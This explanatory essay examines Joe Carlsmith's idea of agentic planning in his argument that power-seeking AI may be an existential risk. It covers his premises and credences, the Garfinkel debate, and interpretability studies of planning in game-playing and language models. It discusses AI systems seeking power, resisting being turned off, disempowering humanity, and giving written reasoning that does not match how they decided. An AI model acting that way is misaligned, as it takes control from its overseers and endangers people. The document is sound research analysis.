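# Agentic planning in Joe Carlsmith's account of APS systems

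## What agentic planning means and where it sits in Carlsmith's argument

Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. For example, a person does this when they decide to go to San Francisco, work out how to get there, book a flight and catch it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) used the term to help identify the kind of AI system he thought people should worry about. He wrote the report in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he then worked, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in 2022.

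Carlsmith asks whether, by 2070, people will build AI systems that permanently take power away from humanity, and whether this would be an existential catastrophe (roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential). He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. He is concerned with unintended power-seeking, meaning active efforts to gain or keep power that the systems' designers did not intend. Such systems would work against people trying to contain the damage, unlike a nuclear meltdown, which does terrible damage and is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the clean-up crew.

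He calls them APS systems, after three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Carlsmith deliberately set this standard lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", though he admits that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. Many smaller systems can meet it together if they more or less fully automate the task.

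A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the world. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether those models would let the system answer questions about as well as a person could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

Advanced capability makes power-seeking dangerous if it happens, while planning and strategic awareness explain why it would happen. In a March 2022 talk for a Harvard lecture series, Carlsmith described these two as necessary for the worry to arise, because the system has to be pursuing something and has to understand the world well enough to notice that power would help. This reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different objectives will by default have reason to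 seek power, because power helps with most objectives.

### The six premises

The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each a credence (a subjective probability), assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. People will be able to build APS systems at a cost they can afford: 65%.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
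4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, doing (say) more than $1 trillion of damage between them: 65%.
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities in order gives running totals of 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The third and fifth premises each reduce the total by 60%, more than any of the others.

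Carlsmith would raise his 5% estimate by a percentage point or two, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen without every premise being true. For example, systems that don't qualify as APS might also seek power. Rohin Shah therefore called the 5% a lower bound in his summary of the report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021). Shah filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then decided he had been too low on the fourth premise and moved to about 4%.

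These figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily, and Carlsmith treats them that way. When he tried low-end and high-end credences for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to above 10%. He left the six credences in the text unchanged, so multiplying them still gives the old estimate.

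Agentic planning is part of the first premise, as something people would have to be able to build, but it matters more in the second. Carlsmith gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because planning combined with strategic awareness might not be that useful. Collections of specialised systems might do the valuable work without adding up to an APS system, or neural networks might do it without planning in the relevant sense.

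The third and fourth premises depend on the concept less obviously. They are about misaligned behaviour, which is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, not from incompetence. Carlsmith compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. Likewise, a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price was pursuing the right objective, so its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. This distinction makes sense only for systems with objectives, which enter the argument through the definition of agentic planning.

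A looser definition of agentic planning makes the second premise easier to believe, because more of the useful systems qualify. But it also gives us less reason to expect a qualifying system to seek power.

### The definition, piece by piece

Carlsmith breaks this kind of thinking into two components:

- (a) the system uses a model of the world that represents how actions lead to outcomes;
- (b) it uses that model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria.

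The criteria are the system's objectives, and they can be complicated. For the traveller, (a) is knowing that the early train reaches the airport in time and the late one doesn't, and (b) is taking the early one for that reason. Agentic planning requires both. A flight simulator models what each movement of the controls would do but doesn't choose any of them. Pulling a hand off a hot stove, Carlsmith's example, brings about a good outcome, but no model of outcomes guides the movement. He calls it a basic "if-then" in the nervous system.

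Some computer programs do (a) and (b) literally, by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring the results, or by working backwards from a desired end state. Carlsmith doesn't require this. He takes no side in the debate over whether human brains do anything similar, because for his purposes people only need to do something *close enough* to (a) and (b) that others can predict them, at least sometimes, by asking what they want and what they think will get it.

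He then holds machines to the same standard. A system can use any algorithm and any form of internal representation, as long as it is close enough to (a) and (b), at some level of abstraction, to justify similar predictions. He talks as though such systems *really* use models to choose their plans. Any difference between doing this and just behaving as if they do would, by hypothesis, not affect the predictions. Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, called this "a very broad definition" and pointed out that it covers human thought, which probably isn't just a planning algorithm either.

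This standard can be applied to neural networks whose inner workings nobody can read, but it has no sharp boundary. Carlsmith accepts that similarity to the human case is a matter of degree and varies along several dimensions, including how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are. He also argues that finding instincts and simple rules inside a system isn't enough to conclude that it doesn't plan, because all complex thought is made of simple steps at some level. What the system does as a whole may still resemble a person planning a trip. Carlsmith adds that the usual contrast between "heuristics" and more systematic thinking often seems to him under-specified.

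Carlsmith says he sees little difference between "agentic planning" and plain "agency". He uses the longer phrase partly because of how people talk. People might easily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm the food, or that a thermostat is "trying" to hold the house at a certain temperature, but hardly anyone would say that the thermostat is *planning* to.

### What a planner doesn't need

Carlsmith spends much of his definition saying what he doesn't assume. He wanted an argument that didn't rely on picturing advanced AI as maximising a utility function. Several of his disclaimers respond to contrasts drawn by the researcher Eric Drexler, who in 2019 proposed an alternative view of AI as a collection of services.

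A planner's objectives can be messy or short-term, and they can change with circumstances. For example, a system may be planning on two consecutive days even if it pursues incompatible objectives on those days. It need not contain an explicit objective function, meaning a formula inside it that it optimises. It also need not be useful to think of the system as maximising expected utility, which would mean always choosing the action with the best probability-weighted result.

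An agentic planner doesn't have to plan all the time, and people don't. Carlsmith explicitly includes "episodic" planners, which plan once someone gives them a task and have no standing objectives between tasks. A system can even plan for a single action.

Nor does it have to be one unified thing. Carlsmith imagines a company automating the long-term strategy work of its chief executive with several separate AI systems:

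- one predicts what a given plan would do to long-term earnings;
- another generates plans that the first predicts will do well;
- a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would deem a plan legal and ethical;
- a fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks and hands them on to further systems.

The system as a whole does agentic planning aimed at raising the company's earnings within the law, because somebody designed it to, even if none of its parts has that goal. A modular system like this therefore counts as an agentic planner even if none of its modules would count on its own.

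A planner also need not be able to modify itself or keep learning after its designers deploy it. It doesn't need a robot body or any particular freedom to act in the world, so a system that only answers questions can qualify. Its plans don't have to be about the outside world, and might concern how to divide its own computing effort on a task.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that anyone can easily tell whether a given system is planning. This is slightly awkward for a standard based on prediction, but it is consistent with one, because facts about a network can warrant a prediction even if nobody has uncovered them yet. Still, in the cases that matter most, people may not know whether the prediction is warranted.

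### Sorting real systems

Carlsmith's clearest examples of agentic planning in 2021 were game-playing programs from DeepMind. MuZero learns a model of a game (chess, Go, shogi, various Atari titles) and uses it to plan its moves. He also counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and various self-driving cars, at least as he understood them at the time.

Carlsmith gives thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills and robots that twitch at random as examples of things that are not agentic planners. None of them does anything close to using a model of the world to plan for the outcomes it causes. He borrows the fire example from the researcher Katja Grace, who often uses it to illustrate something that isn't an agent but meets many proposed definitions of one, because it brings about a certain type of outcome fairly robustly. Carlsmith's definition excludes fires, which a definition based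 only on results would include. His predictive standard suggests why, since attributing beliefs to a fire doesn't help anyone predict how it will spread.

Carlsmith was unsure about some cases. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he thought it was an open question whether the program does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting in light of them. He thought that a system like GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI trained to predict human text, could do something like agentic planning in producing its output, but that the output people had seen didn't necessarily show whether it did. He found many animal behaviours just as unclear.

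These judgments are about the systems of 2021, and Carlsmith's view of the field has changed since. In a 2025 essay, he wrote that existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions he considers prerequisites for the worrying kind of power-seeking.

The most useful of his examples is probably one that fails. Suppose someone gives a GPT-3-like system a prompt announcing that an excellent business plan follows, and it writes one. The text is a plan, possibly a good one. Carlsmith says that this doesn't qualify as agentic planning, because the system did not generate the plan *in order to* select actions that promote its own objectives. A novelist who works out a bank robbery for chapter nine has a plan for a robbery, and isn't planning one. (The novelist is planning something else, namely a novel. In the same way, the language model might conceivably be planning *something*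 when it writes, but the business plan on the page is no evidence of it.)

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) returns to this case and separates conditions that the 2021 phrase "makes and executes plans" had combined. He distinguishes the *capability* for agentic planning from behaviour that such planning actually drives. A language model might have the capability and still, on a given occasion, not choose its words by predicting their consequences and comparing them with the alternatives. He adds that people can also plan, but act without doing so much of the time. He further requires that the system's later behaviour be coherent enough to carry out the plan.

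### How the three properties come apart

AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness. It models only the Go board, so it cannot represent what having more computing power would do for it. It also lacks advanced capability, since beating the best humans at Go gives very little power over anything else. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fall short on strategic awareness too. As he understood it, they combined long-range route planning on a fairly sparse map with short-term predictions about behaviour on the road, though he says he hadn't investigated this.

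A system can't be strategically aware without being an agentic planner, because Carlsmith defines strategic awareness only for agentic planners. However much a language model has learned about coups and corporate takeovers, it isn't strategically aware in his sense unless it uses that knowledge to make plans of its own. His definition of advanced capability, however, doesn't require planning. A system could in principle outperform the best human scientists without planning anything, and Carlsmith's doubts about his second premise are largely about how often advanced capability will come without planning.

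Carlsmith lists "muddyness about abstractions in this vicinity" among his top candidates for how arguments like his might mislead, and he expects many of the concepts to change as people gain experience with advanced AI. He uses them anyway because he thinks something like them is central to many people's worries about AI. In a footnote, he considers dropping them and talking directly about AI systems that cause catastrophes, but one would still need some reason to expect AI systems to behave that way. The strongest reason he could find was instrumental convergence, and he thought the case for it was strongest when it relied on expecting something like agentic planning to develop.

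## Which systems count as planning

Carlsmith's definition is broad enough that he and one of his reviewers, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel wrote his objections on Open Philanthropy's form *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Carlsmith published the reviews with his replies in December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and the argument continued in the comments.

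### Ben-planning and Joe-planning

Garfinkel starts from a system's policy, its overall mapping from inputs to actions. A system can improve its policy by trying things in the real world and adjusting to the results, which is learning from experience. It can also simulate how different policies would do and adjust to the predictions. Garfinkel calls this planning when the simulation is internal to the system. He admits that the line between learning and planning isn't firm. OpenAI's robot hand Dactyl practised with a Rubik's cube in a simulator, and people say that it *learned* there because the simulator feels external to it.

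On this view, a planner must be able to get better at some tasks without any new experience. If Garfinkel had to run errands immediately, he might take an inefficient route, but with time to think he would probably find a better one. A simple feedforward network, in which signals pass once through a fixed stack of layers, seems unable to improve in this way. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are frozen after training, and giving it more time doesn't change its answer. Garfinkel wrote that he didn't see how such a network could plan, however large it was or however long it was trained. He was more open to networks with recurrence, where the state at one step feeds into the next, because extra steps could serve as time to think.

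Carlsmith replied that he had a different concept in mind, which concerns how a system decides what to do in a particular case. In his sense, a system is planning if it models what its possible actions would lead to and chooses on that basis, even if its policy doesn't change. He thought a frozen feedforward network could in principle do whatever people do when they plan a trip.

He later named the two concepts "Ben-planning" and "Joe-planning". Both involve something like running simulations. In Joe-planning, the simulations at least partly determine the output, "in the right way". In Ben-planning, they leave the system with a different and better policy.

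### AlphaGo with and without search

Garfinkel's main example was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Without the search, a network assigns each legal move a probability based on the board position, and the program uses those probabilities to choose its move.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the search in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modelled on AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero. The search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows possible moves and replies. The move probabilities from the engine's neural network guide which lines the search explores, and a separate output predicts the game's result from each position reached. The search visits promising moves more often, and the engine plays the most visited move. People can give the engine more time by allowing more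 visits.

AlphaGo with search is a planner on both Garfinkel's and Carlsmith's views. Without search, it isn't one for Garfinkel, because although it might play as well as a human, giving it more time on a turn wouldn't improve its move. For Carlsmith, it is still planning if the network's layers work through the consequences of possible moves and that determines its choice, but not if they only recognise good-looking positions.

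Carlsmith suggested telling the concepts apart by giving a system the same input twice. A Ben-planner could do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first. This test doesn't quite fit Garfinkel's example. If AlphaGo throws away its search tree after choosing a move, it will do no better when it meets the same position again with the same search budget. But it can use more time on one turn, like the person with the errands, which seems to be the test Garfinkel wanted.

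Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, challenged Garfinkel on the version without search. Kokotajlo agreed that it probably wasn't running detailed simulations, but thought a big enough network eventually would with enough training, because the simplest circuit that scored well would do something like that. Garfinkel doubted this. He accepted that a feedforward network could conceivably plan, in a looser sense, but only if it had "a really huge number of layers", because planning tends to take many steps in sequence. He thought eight layers were far too few, and Kokotajlo agreed. Another commenter argued that most of the benefit of search comes from the first few positions examined, and that a network can reuse its layers.

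Garfinkel and Carlsmith never settled which concept matters more for safety. Garfinkel said that if both versions of AlphaGo count as planning, he no longer understood the purpose of the distinction. Carlsmith conceded that shallow networks would struggle to do much Joe-planning, and that Ben-planning brings extra danger because a system can change its own behaviour without new data. He still based his argument on Joe-planning, because that kind of planning is enough for a system to notice that gaining power would help it.

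### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

In 2021 this was mostly a dispute about what networks could do in principle. Researchers have since looked inside some of them.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela with its search switched off, which is close to Garfinkel's searchless AlphaGo. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in one pass. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that the full network solved and a weaker version of Leela could not. They then looked for signs that the network represents the move the player will make after the opponent replies.

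They found three:

- They replaced the network's internal activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this on the square where the player's next move would land did unusual damage, enough on average to cut the correct first move from, say, 50% probability to 13%.
- One component carries information from that future square back to the square of the current move. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, cut the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
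- A simple probe (a small model trained to read information out of a network's activity) could identify the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence for Joe-planning in a frozen feedforward network, and 15 layers isn't a huge number. It isn't evidence for Ben-planning, because the network makes the same single pass however hard the puzzle is. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so their results don't tell us how often Leela uses it. Representing one good line of play also isn't the same as comparing it with others. Cruz (2025) partly addresses this last point in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that Leela represents several possible sequences of moves and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position.

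But a system can model the future without basing its move on that model. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles where the right move appeared in Leela's middle layers but the network played a different one. The look-ahead still worked in these cases, but later layers overrode it in favour of safer play, often rejecting a sacrifice for a quiet move. When they shifted the network's activity away from safer play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. So under Carlsmith's definition, the same network can plan its move in one position and fail to in another, even though it looks ahead in both.

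The best evidence on Garfinkel's test comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no explicit world-model, but its network is recurrent and makes three internal passes before each move.

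Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step there or push a box from it, and in which direction. Together, the readings form a map of the agent's intended route. The map grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. The researchers then edited the map to make the agent take the longer of two paths, which worked 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Redirecting a box was harder and succeeded 56% to 81% of the time.

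They also made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra internal passes. Its plans improved during the wait, and it then solved levels that it otherwise couldn't. During training, this ability appeared at about the same time as the internal plans. The agent therefore meets both criteria, because its plans determine its moves and improve with more time and no new learning. It is the kind of recurrent network that Garfinkel had been open to. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, a feedforward network, which fits better with Carlsmith's side of the argument.

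Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the planning mechanism in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Some of the network's connections encode how each action changes a position, so they are quite literally part of a world-model. When a planned path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases its last few steps so that another path can emerge.

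### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models are harder to study because nobody has a list of their possible moves. Poetry provides a fairly clean test for planning, which is whether a model chooses its rhyme before it starts the line or only when it reaches the end.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the last word of a line of poetry before it starts writing the line. They gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and found internal features (patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable) for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for a different word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Planning or Improvisation?*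 (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment and tries to extend it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that choosing a rhyme early isn't enough to show planning. The chosen word also has to shape the words before it so that it fits when it arrives, which they call backward planning. Reading a future word out of a model's activity is also weak evidence of planning, since a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would be easy to predict even if it did no planning.

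One study tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In a simple task, the model had to write "an" rather than "a" because the next word would be "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, and it did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the coming word. Results were weaker for rhyming couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and changing its rhyme features moved it to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But although it had a target rhyme, it mostly didn't write towards it, since the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach.

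Other work is more favourable to planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports both forward and backward planning of rhymes across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The choice of measure probably matters, because the intermediate words did change in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, and a test that accepted any change would have counted this as backward planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the end of the first line and at the line break, and that larger models have more of it there. That evidence comes from probes, so it is open to Hanna and Ameisen's objection.

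Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break in the four models he tested, all under 3 billion parameters. When he replaced all of the model's activity there with activity from a poem that rhymed differently, the rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. He thinks this limits where the Anthropic result applies, but doesn't claim to refute it.

None of these experiments gave a model longer to think, so they all bear on Joe-planning. They support the modest conclusion that some language models select a future word, which influences the words they write before it, and that larger models do this better. The open models are much smaller than the ones companies now use as agents.

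### A language-model agent that writes its plan down

Suppose someone asks a current agent to move a company's website to a new server without taking it offline. The agent reasons at length and notes that redirecting visitors first would send them to an empty server, so it decides to copy the files, test the copy and only then redirect visitors. It writes down this plan, runs the commands one at a time, reads the results and changes the plan when a test fails.

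On Carlsmith's view, the remark about the empty server is a model of what an action would cause, and the user's request supplies the objective. If the agent copies the files first *because* it predicted the empty server, it is planning, even though the objective came from someone else and lasts only as long as the job. The agent also acts on its plan, unlike GPT-3 in Carlsmith's example, which only produces the text of a business plan.

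Garfinkel's view is a little harder to apply. The model produces each word in a single pass with frozen weights, which is the kind of network he doubted could plan. But each word becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the whole process has a form of recurrence. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to reason before they answer. These models generally do better on hard mathematics and programming problems when they can reason for longer, so they pass the more-time test in those areas, up to a point.

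Garfinkel offered the test only as a necessary condition, and passing it isn't enough for Ben-planning. A person doing long division would pass, for example, because they do better with more time and paper. To count as Ben-planning, a system has to use the extra time to predict what different actions would do, as the agent does when it spots the empty server.

It is also unclear whether the agent's *policy* has improved. The rule that produces the next word from everything written so far is the same as before, but the agent would now handle the website differently because its notes are part of its input. If someone restarts it without the notes, the improvement is lost. For these agents, the answer depends on what counts as part of "the policy", and Carlsmith had complained that he wasn't sure what Garfinkel included in it.

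A model's written plan may not drive its action, because the model can decide first and write its reasons afterwards. One reader of Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* pointed out that this looks much like the rhyming case. In a mathematics example, Claude settled on the number that the calculation should end with, and then worked out steps that would get there. Those steps didn't produce the answer, but Claude may well have used something like planning to write them. So an unfaithful explanation is evidence that the written plan isn't the real one, but the system may still be planning.

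We can check whether the text drives the agent's actions by editing the plan, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. Suppose we swap two steps in the website plan without telling the agent. If it redirects visitors to an empty server, the text was driving its actions. If it notices the problem and restores the order, the text didn't fully determine its actions, but the agent has modelled the effects of an action and chosen accordingly, which is what Carlsmith requires. On very long jobs, where an agent has to restart from its notes, the notes must at least partly guide its actions because nothing else carries over.

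An agent like this therefore very probably does Joe-planning sometimes, and Carlsmith doesn't require it to do so always. The case for Ben-planning is nearly as strong if we count the notes as part of the system. We can't infer from either conclusion whether a particular action came from a plan.

### Intention, and whether the inside matters

Philosophers have a similar debate about human action. On a simple account that Donald Davidson made influential in 1963, a person acts when the right belief and desire cause their behavior. Carlsmith's terms closely match this account, with a world-model in the role of beliefs and an objective in the role of a desire.

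Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this leaves out intention. A plan in his sense is a commitment as well as a description of steps. Someone can want to go to San Francisco for years without doing anything about it. Once they intend to go, the matter is settled unless they find a reason to reconsider, and they start forming further intentions, such as to book a flight and set an alarm.

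Carlsmith's two components of planning, modelling outcomes and selecting actions by them, don't include commitment to a plan. AlphaGo can work out its best move afresh every turn and still qualify. The Sokoban agent is closer to Bratman's account because it keeps a route from step to step and revises it when it fails. The website agent's list of steps also resembles an intention, provided the agent doesn't abandon it without reason. Carlsmith's later requirement that a system behave coherently enough to carry out its plan brings his account somewhat closer to Bratman's.

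Carlsmith's phrase "in the right way" raises an older problem, which is that a belief and a desire can cause what someone does without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers have never agreed on how to rule out such cases, and Carlsmith doesn't try to. He said his definition of Joe-planning wasn't ideal.

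A separate question is whether a planner needs any particular internal structure. Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. On this view, we look inside the system only after deciding that it has beliefs, to find which states we might call beliefs. Carlsmith can sound like Dennett because his "close enough" standard is about prediction.

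But several of Carlsmith's judgments make sense only if planning depends on what happens inside the system. He wasn't sure whether AlphaStar was planning, even though people had watched it play plenty of StarCraft. He told Garfinkel that Joe-planning requires something like simulations. He also allowed that a system could behave *as if* it sought power because training had given it crude habits, without any Joe-planning. The most consistent reading is that he requires a certain internal structure, describes it very loosely, and uses prediction to decide how loose the description can be.

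In familiar situations, a system with a large stock of good habits and a system that models consequences may behave identically on every test anyone has run. Their behavior may differ when circumstances change, because habits carry over only as far as the new case resembles the old ones, while a planner can work out what a new action would achieve.

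## Whether powerful AI systems will be agentic planners

Carlsmith's second premise is that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems once they can. He takes for granted that people will want to automate science, engineering, business strategy and other work that grants power. He has to show that they will do this with systems that plan and are strategically aware, even though other kinds of system might also be able to do the work.

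Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material for making them. He would then say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fire-resistant one. So the premise can be true even if nobody wants agentic planning for its own sake, as long as people want something that comes with it.

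### Three reasons to expect planners

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting agentic planning is that it is useful. A system that can predict the results of its actions can cope with new situations where it gets few attempts. A company launching a product faces such a situation, and so does an army. Strategic awareness is useful too. For example, a system running a political campaign has to know who holds power and what they could do with it.

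Planning may be useful even in systems that only give advice. A system asked to forecast an election, for example, may do better if it plans which data to collect and which lines of reasoning to follow. But people often want more than advice. Carlsmith quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who pointed out that drivers who use Google Maps really want to be at their destination without having to drive there, rather than to get good directions.

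Planners may also be the most efficient systems to build. Many useful jobs, perhaps most, have very little training data (there aren't a million examples of good railway designs, for instance). Developers may therefore prefer to build one system that learns new tasks quickly. Carlsmith suggests they might do this by training planners in environments full of other agents, then fine-tuning them for particular jobs. Strategic awareness would also be hard to leave out, since internet text contains so much about people, companies and governments.

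Finally, planning might appear without anyone intending it. If planning is a good way to do a task, then enough training on the task could produce it, even if the task is just predicting text, and the designers might not be able to tell. Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, which selected only for reproduction but did so hard enough that it eventually produced humans, who plan for all sorts of things. Garfinkel thought the claim about training was almost certainly wrong as a general rule, given his doubts about feedforward networks. Leela's look-ahead is evidence against his view, at least in Carlsmith's sense of planning, but it's weak evidence about tasks that, unlike chess, don't reward looking ahead.

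Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems aren't uniquely useful. His other two reasons would still apply, but one would be weaker, because training is less likely to produce planning by accident if planning doesn't help with the task.

### Tasks that may not need planning

Carlsmith also collects arguments against his premise, many of them from an unpublished list by Garfinkel. Translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond don't seem to need planning, at least at the level AI had reached in 2021. Perhaps most work in science or business strategy will turn out not to need it either.

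People are also bad at guessing which abilities a task requires. They see that humans use some ability to do a job and conclude that a machine will need it too, but Carlsmith's impression is that such claims have often been wrong. For example, people might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars managed with little of it. Similarly, squirrels bury nuts for the winter, probably without thinking much about the future.

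This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't favour non-planning systems as clearly as it seems to. Carlsmith's other examples include StarCraft and writing code, where nobody knew whether the AI systems were planning.

Specialised systems may have less need to plan, and they have other advantages. A system for cancer research doesn't need to know how to hack computers or run an investment fund, and would be less dangerous without those skills. Specialised tools can also perform better. Garfinkel's example is the iPhone, whose torch and camera are worse than the best torches and cameras. But people still carry the phone, because one device is handier than several. Similarly, one assistant for email, scheduling and travel saves someone the trouble of coordinating three, and a general-purpose robot can remain in use when a factory changes its product.

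Developers might also avoid building planners because planners bring the risks that Carlsmith is worried about and may be more likely to deserve moral concern. He doesn't rely on either reason to stop people from building them, since some developers will be less careful than others.

On Open Philanthropy's reviewer form, Garfinkel questioned whether planning is inherently useful, arguing that a learner with enough experience can do anything a planner can. For example, AlphaGo without search could match the standard version if it played enough games. He still accepted Carlsmith's conclusion, because getting that much experience is often impractical. A company can't, for instance, launch ten million products to find out which ones sell. He therefore thought the main reason to expect planners is that they reach the same performance much more efficiently.

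Carlsmith replied that for some tasks he found it hard to see any substitute for planning. He imagined a system that arrives on a new planet and has to build a working car from unfamiliar materials by a deadline. Knowing about other cars would help, but the system would still have to work out how these materials would behave. He and Garfinkel also disagree partly because they mean different things by "planning", since what Garfinkel calls learning can produce a system that plans in Carlsmith's sense, as it did with Leela.

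### Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of superintelligence as a mind that rationally pursues its goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He suggested looking instead at what AI developers produce, which is systems that perform tasks as a service. A growing collection of these services could eventually do everything people expect from a general superintelligence. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

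*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns but doesn't want to take over the world, or even to get better at translating.

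A bounded service can still plan. A travel service asked to get someone to San Francisco by Friday for under $400 has to predict which connections will work and choose between them. It is therefore an episodic planner, which Carlsmith's definition includes. Carlsmith also notes that many of Drexler's arguments are about self-improving or unbounded agents, which his own premise doesn't require. So a world of AI services would only count against the premise if those services didn't plan, either individually or together.

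Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model fitted reality "quite well", although large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. One language model can translate, write code and answer legal questions, which doesn't fit very well with a picture of separate specialists. But companies sell these models as services, and most of the jobs people give them are bounded.

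In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", designed to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of its answers. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including work on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail on AI agents by estimating how likely an action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

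In Carlsmith's terms, a Scientist AI would model the world but wouldn't use the model to select actions. But a very capable question-answerer might get better answers by planning how to find them, so its designers would need a way to prevent planning or make it harmless. The proposal also isn't much evidence against Carlsmith's premise, because Bengio and his colleagues start from the observation that the leading companies are increasingly focused on building agents, and their guardrail is meant for a world in which people run agents anyway. Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. The strongest models that companies sell in late 2026 are still general-purpose and work as agents.

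### Splitting up the chief executive's job

A company might also build an APS system out of parts that aren't APS systems themselves. Carlsmith's example, in which several AI systems share a chief executive's strategy work, shows how this could happen. Suppose the company makes bicycles and wants a plan for the next ten years:

- The plan generator suggests closing the oldest factory, opening shops in Brazil, or bribing an official to win a city contract.
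- The earnings predictor estimates that these would add $20 million, $50 million and $80 million.
- The legal and ethical predictor expects a panel of human judges to reject the bribe and accept the other two plans.
- The last system breaks the Brazil plan into leases, hiring and shipping, and passes each job on to another system.

The earnings predictor will estimate the effects of any plan, good or bad, and the last system will divide up whatever plan it receives. But together the four systems select the legal plan that earns the most, so the combined system is an agentic planner. If the predictor can also represent how power over suppliers or regulators would affect earnings, the combined system has strategic awareness too.

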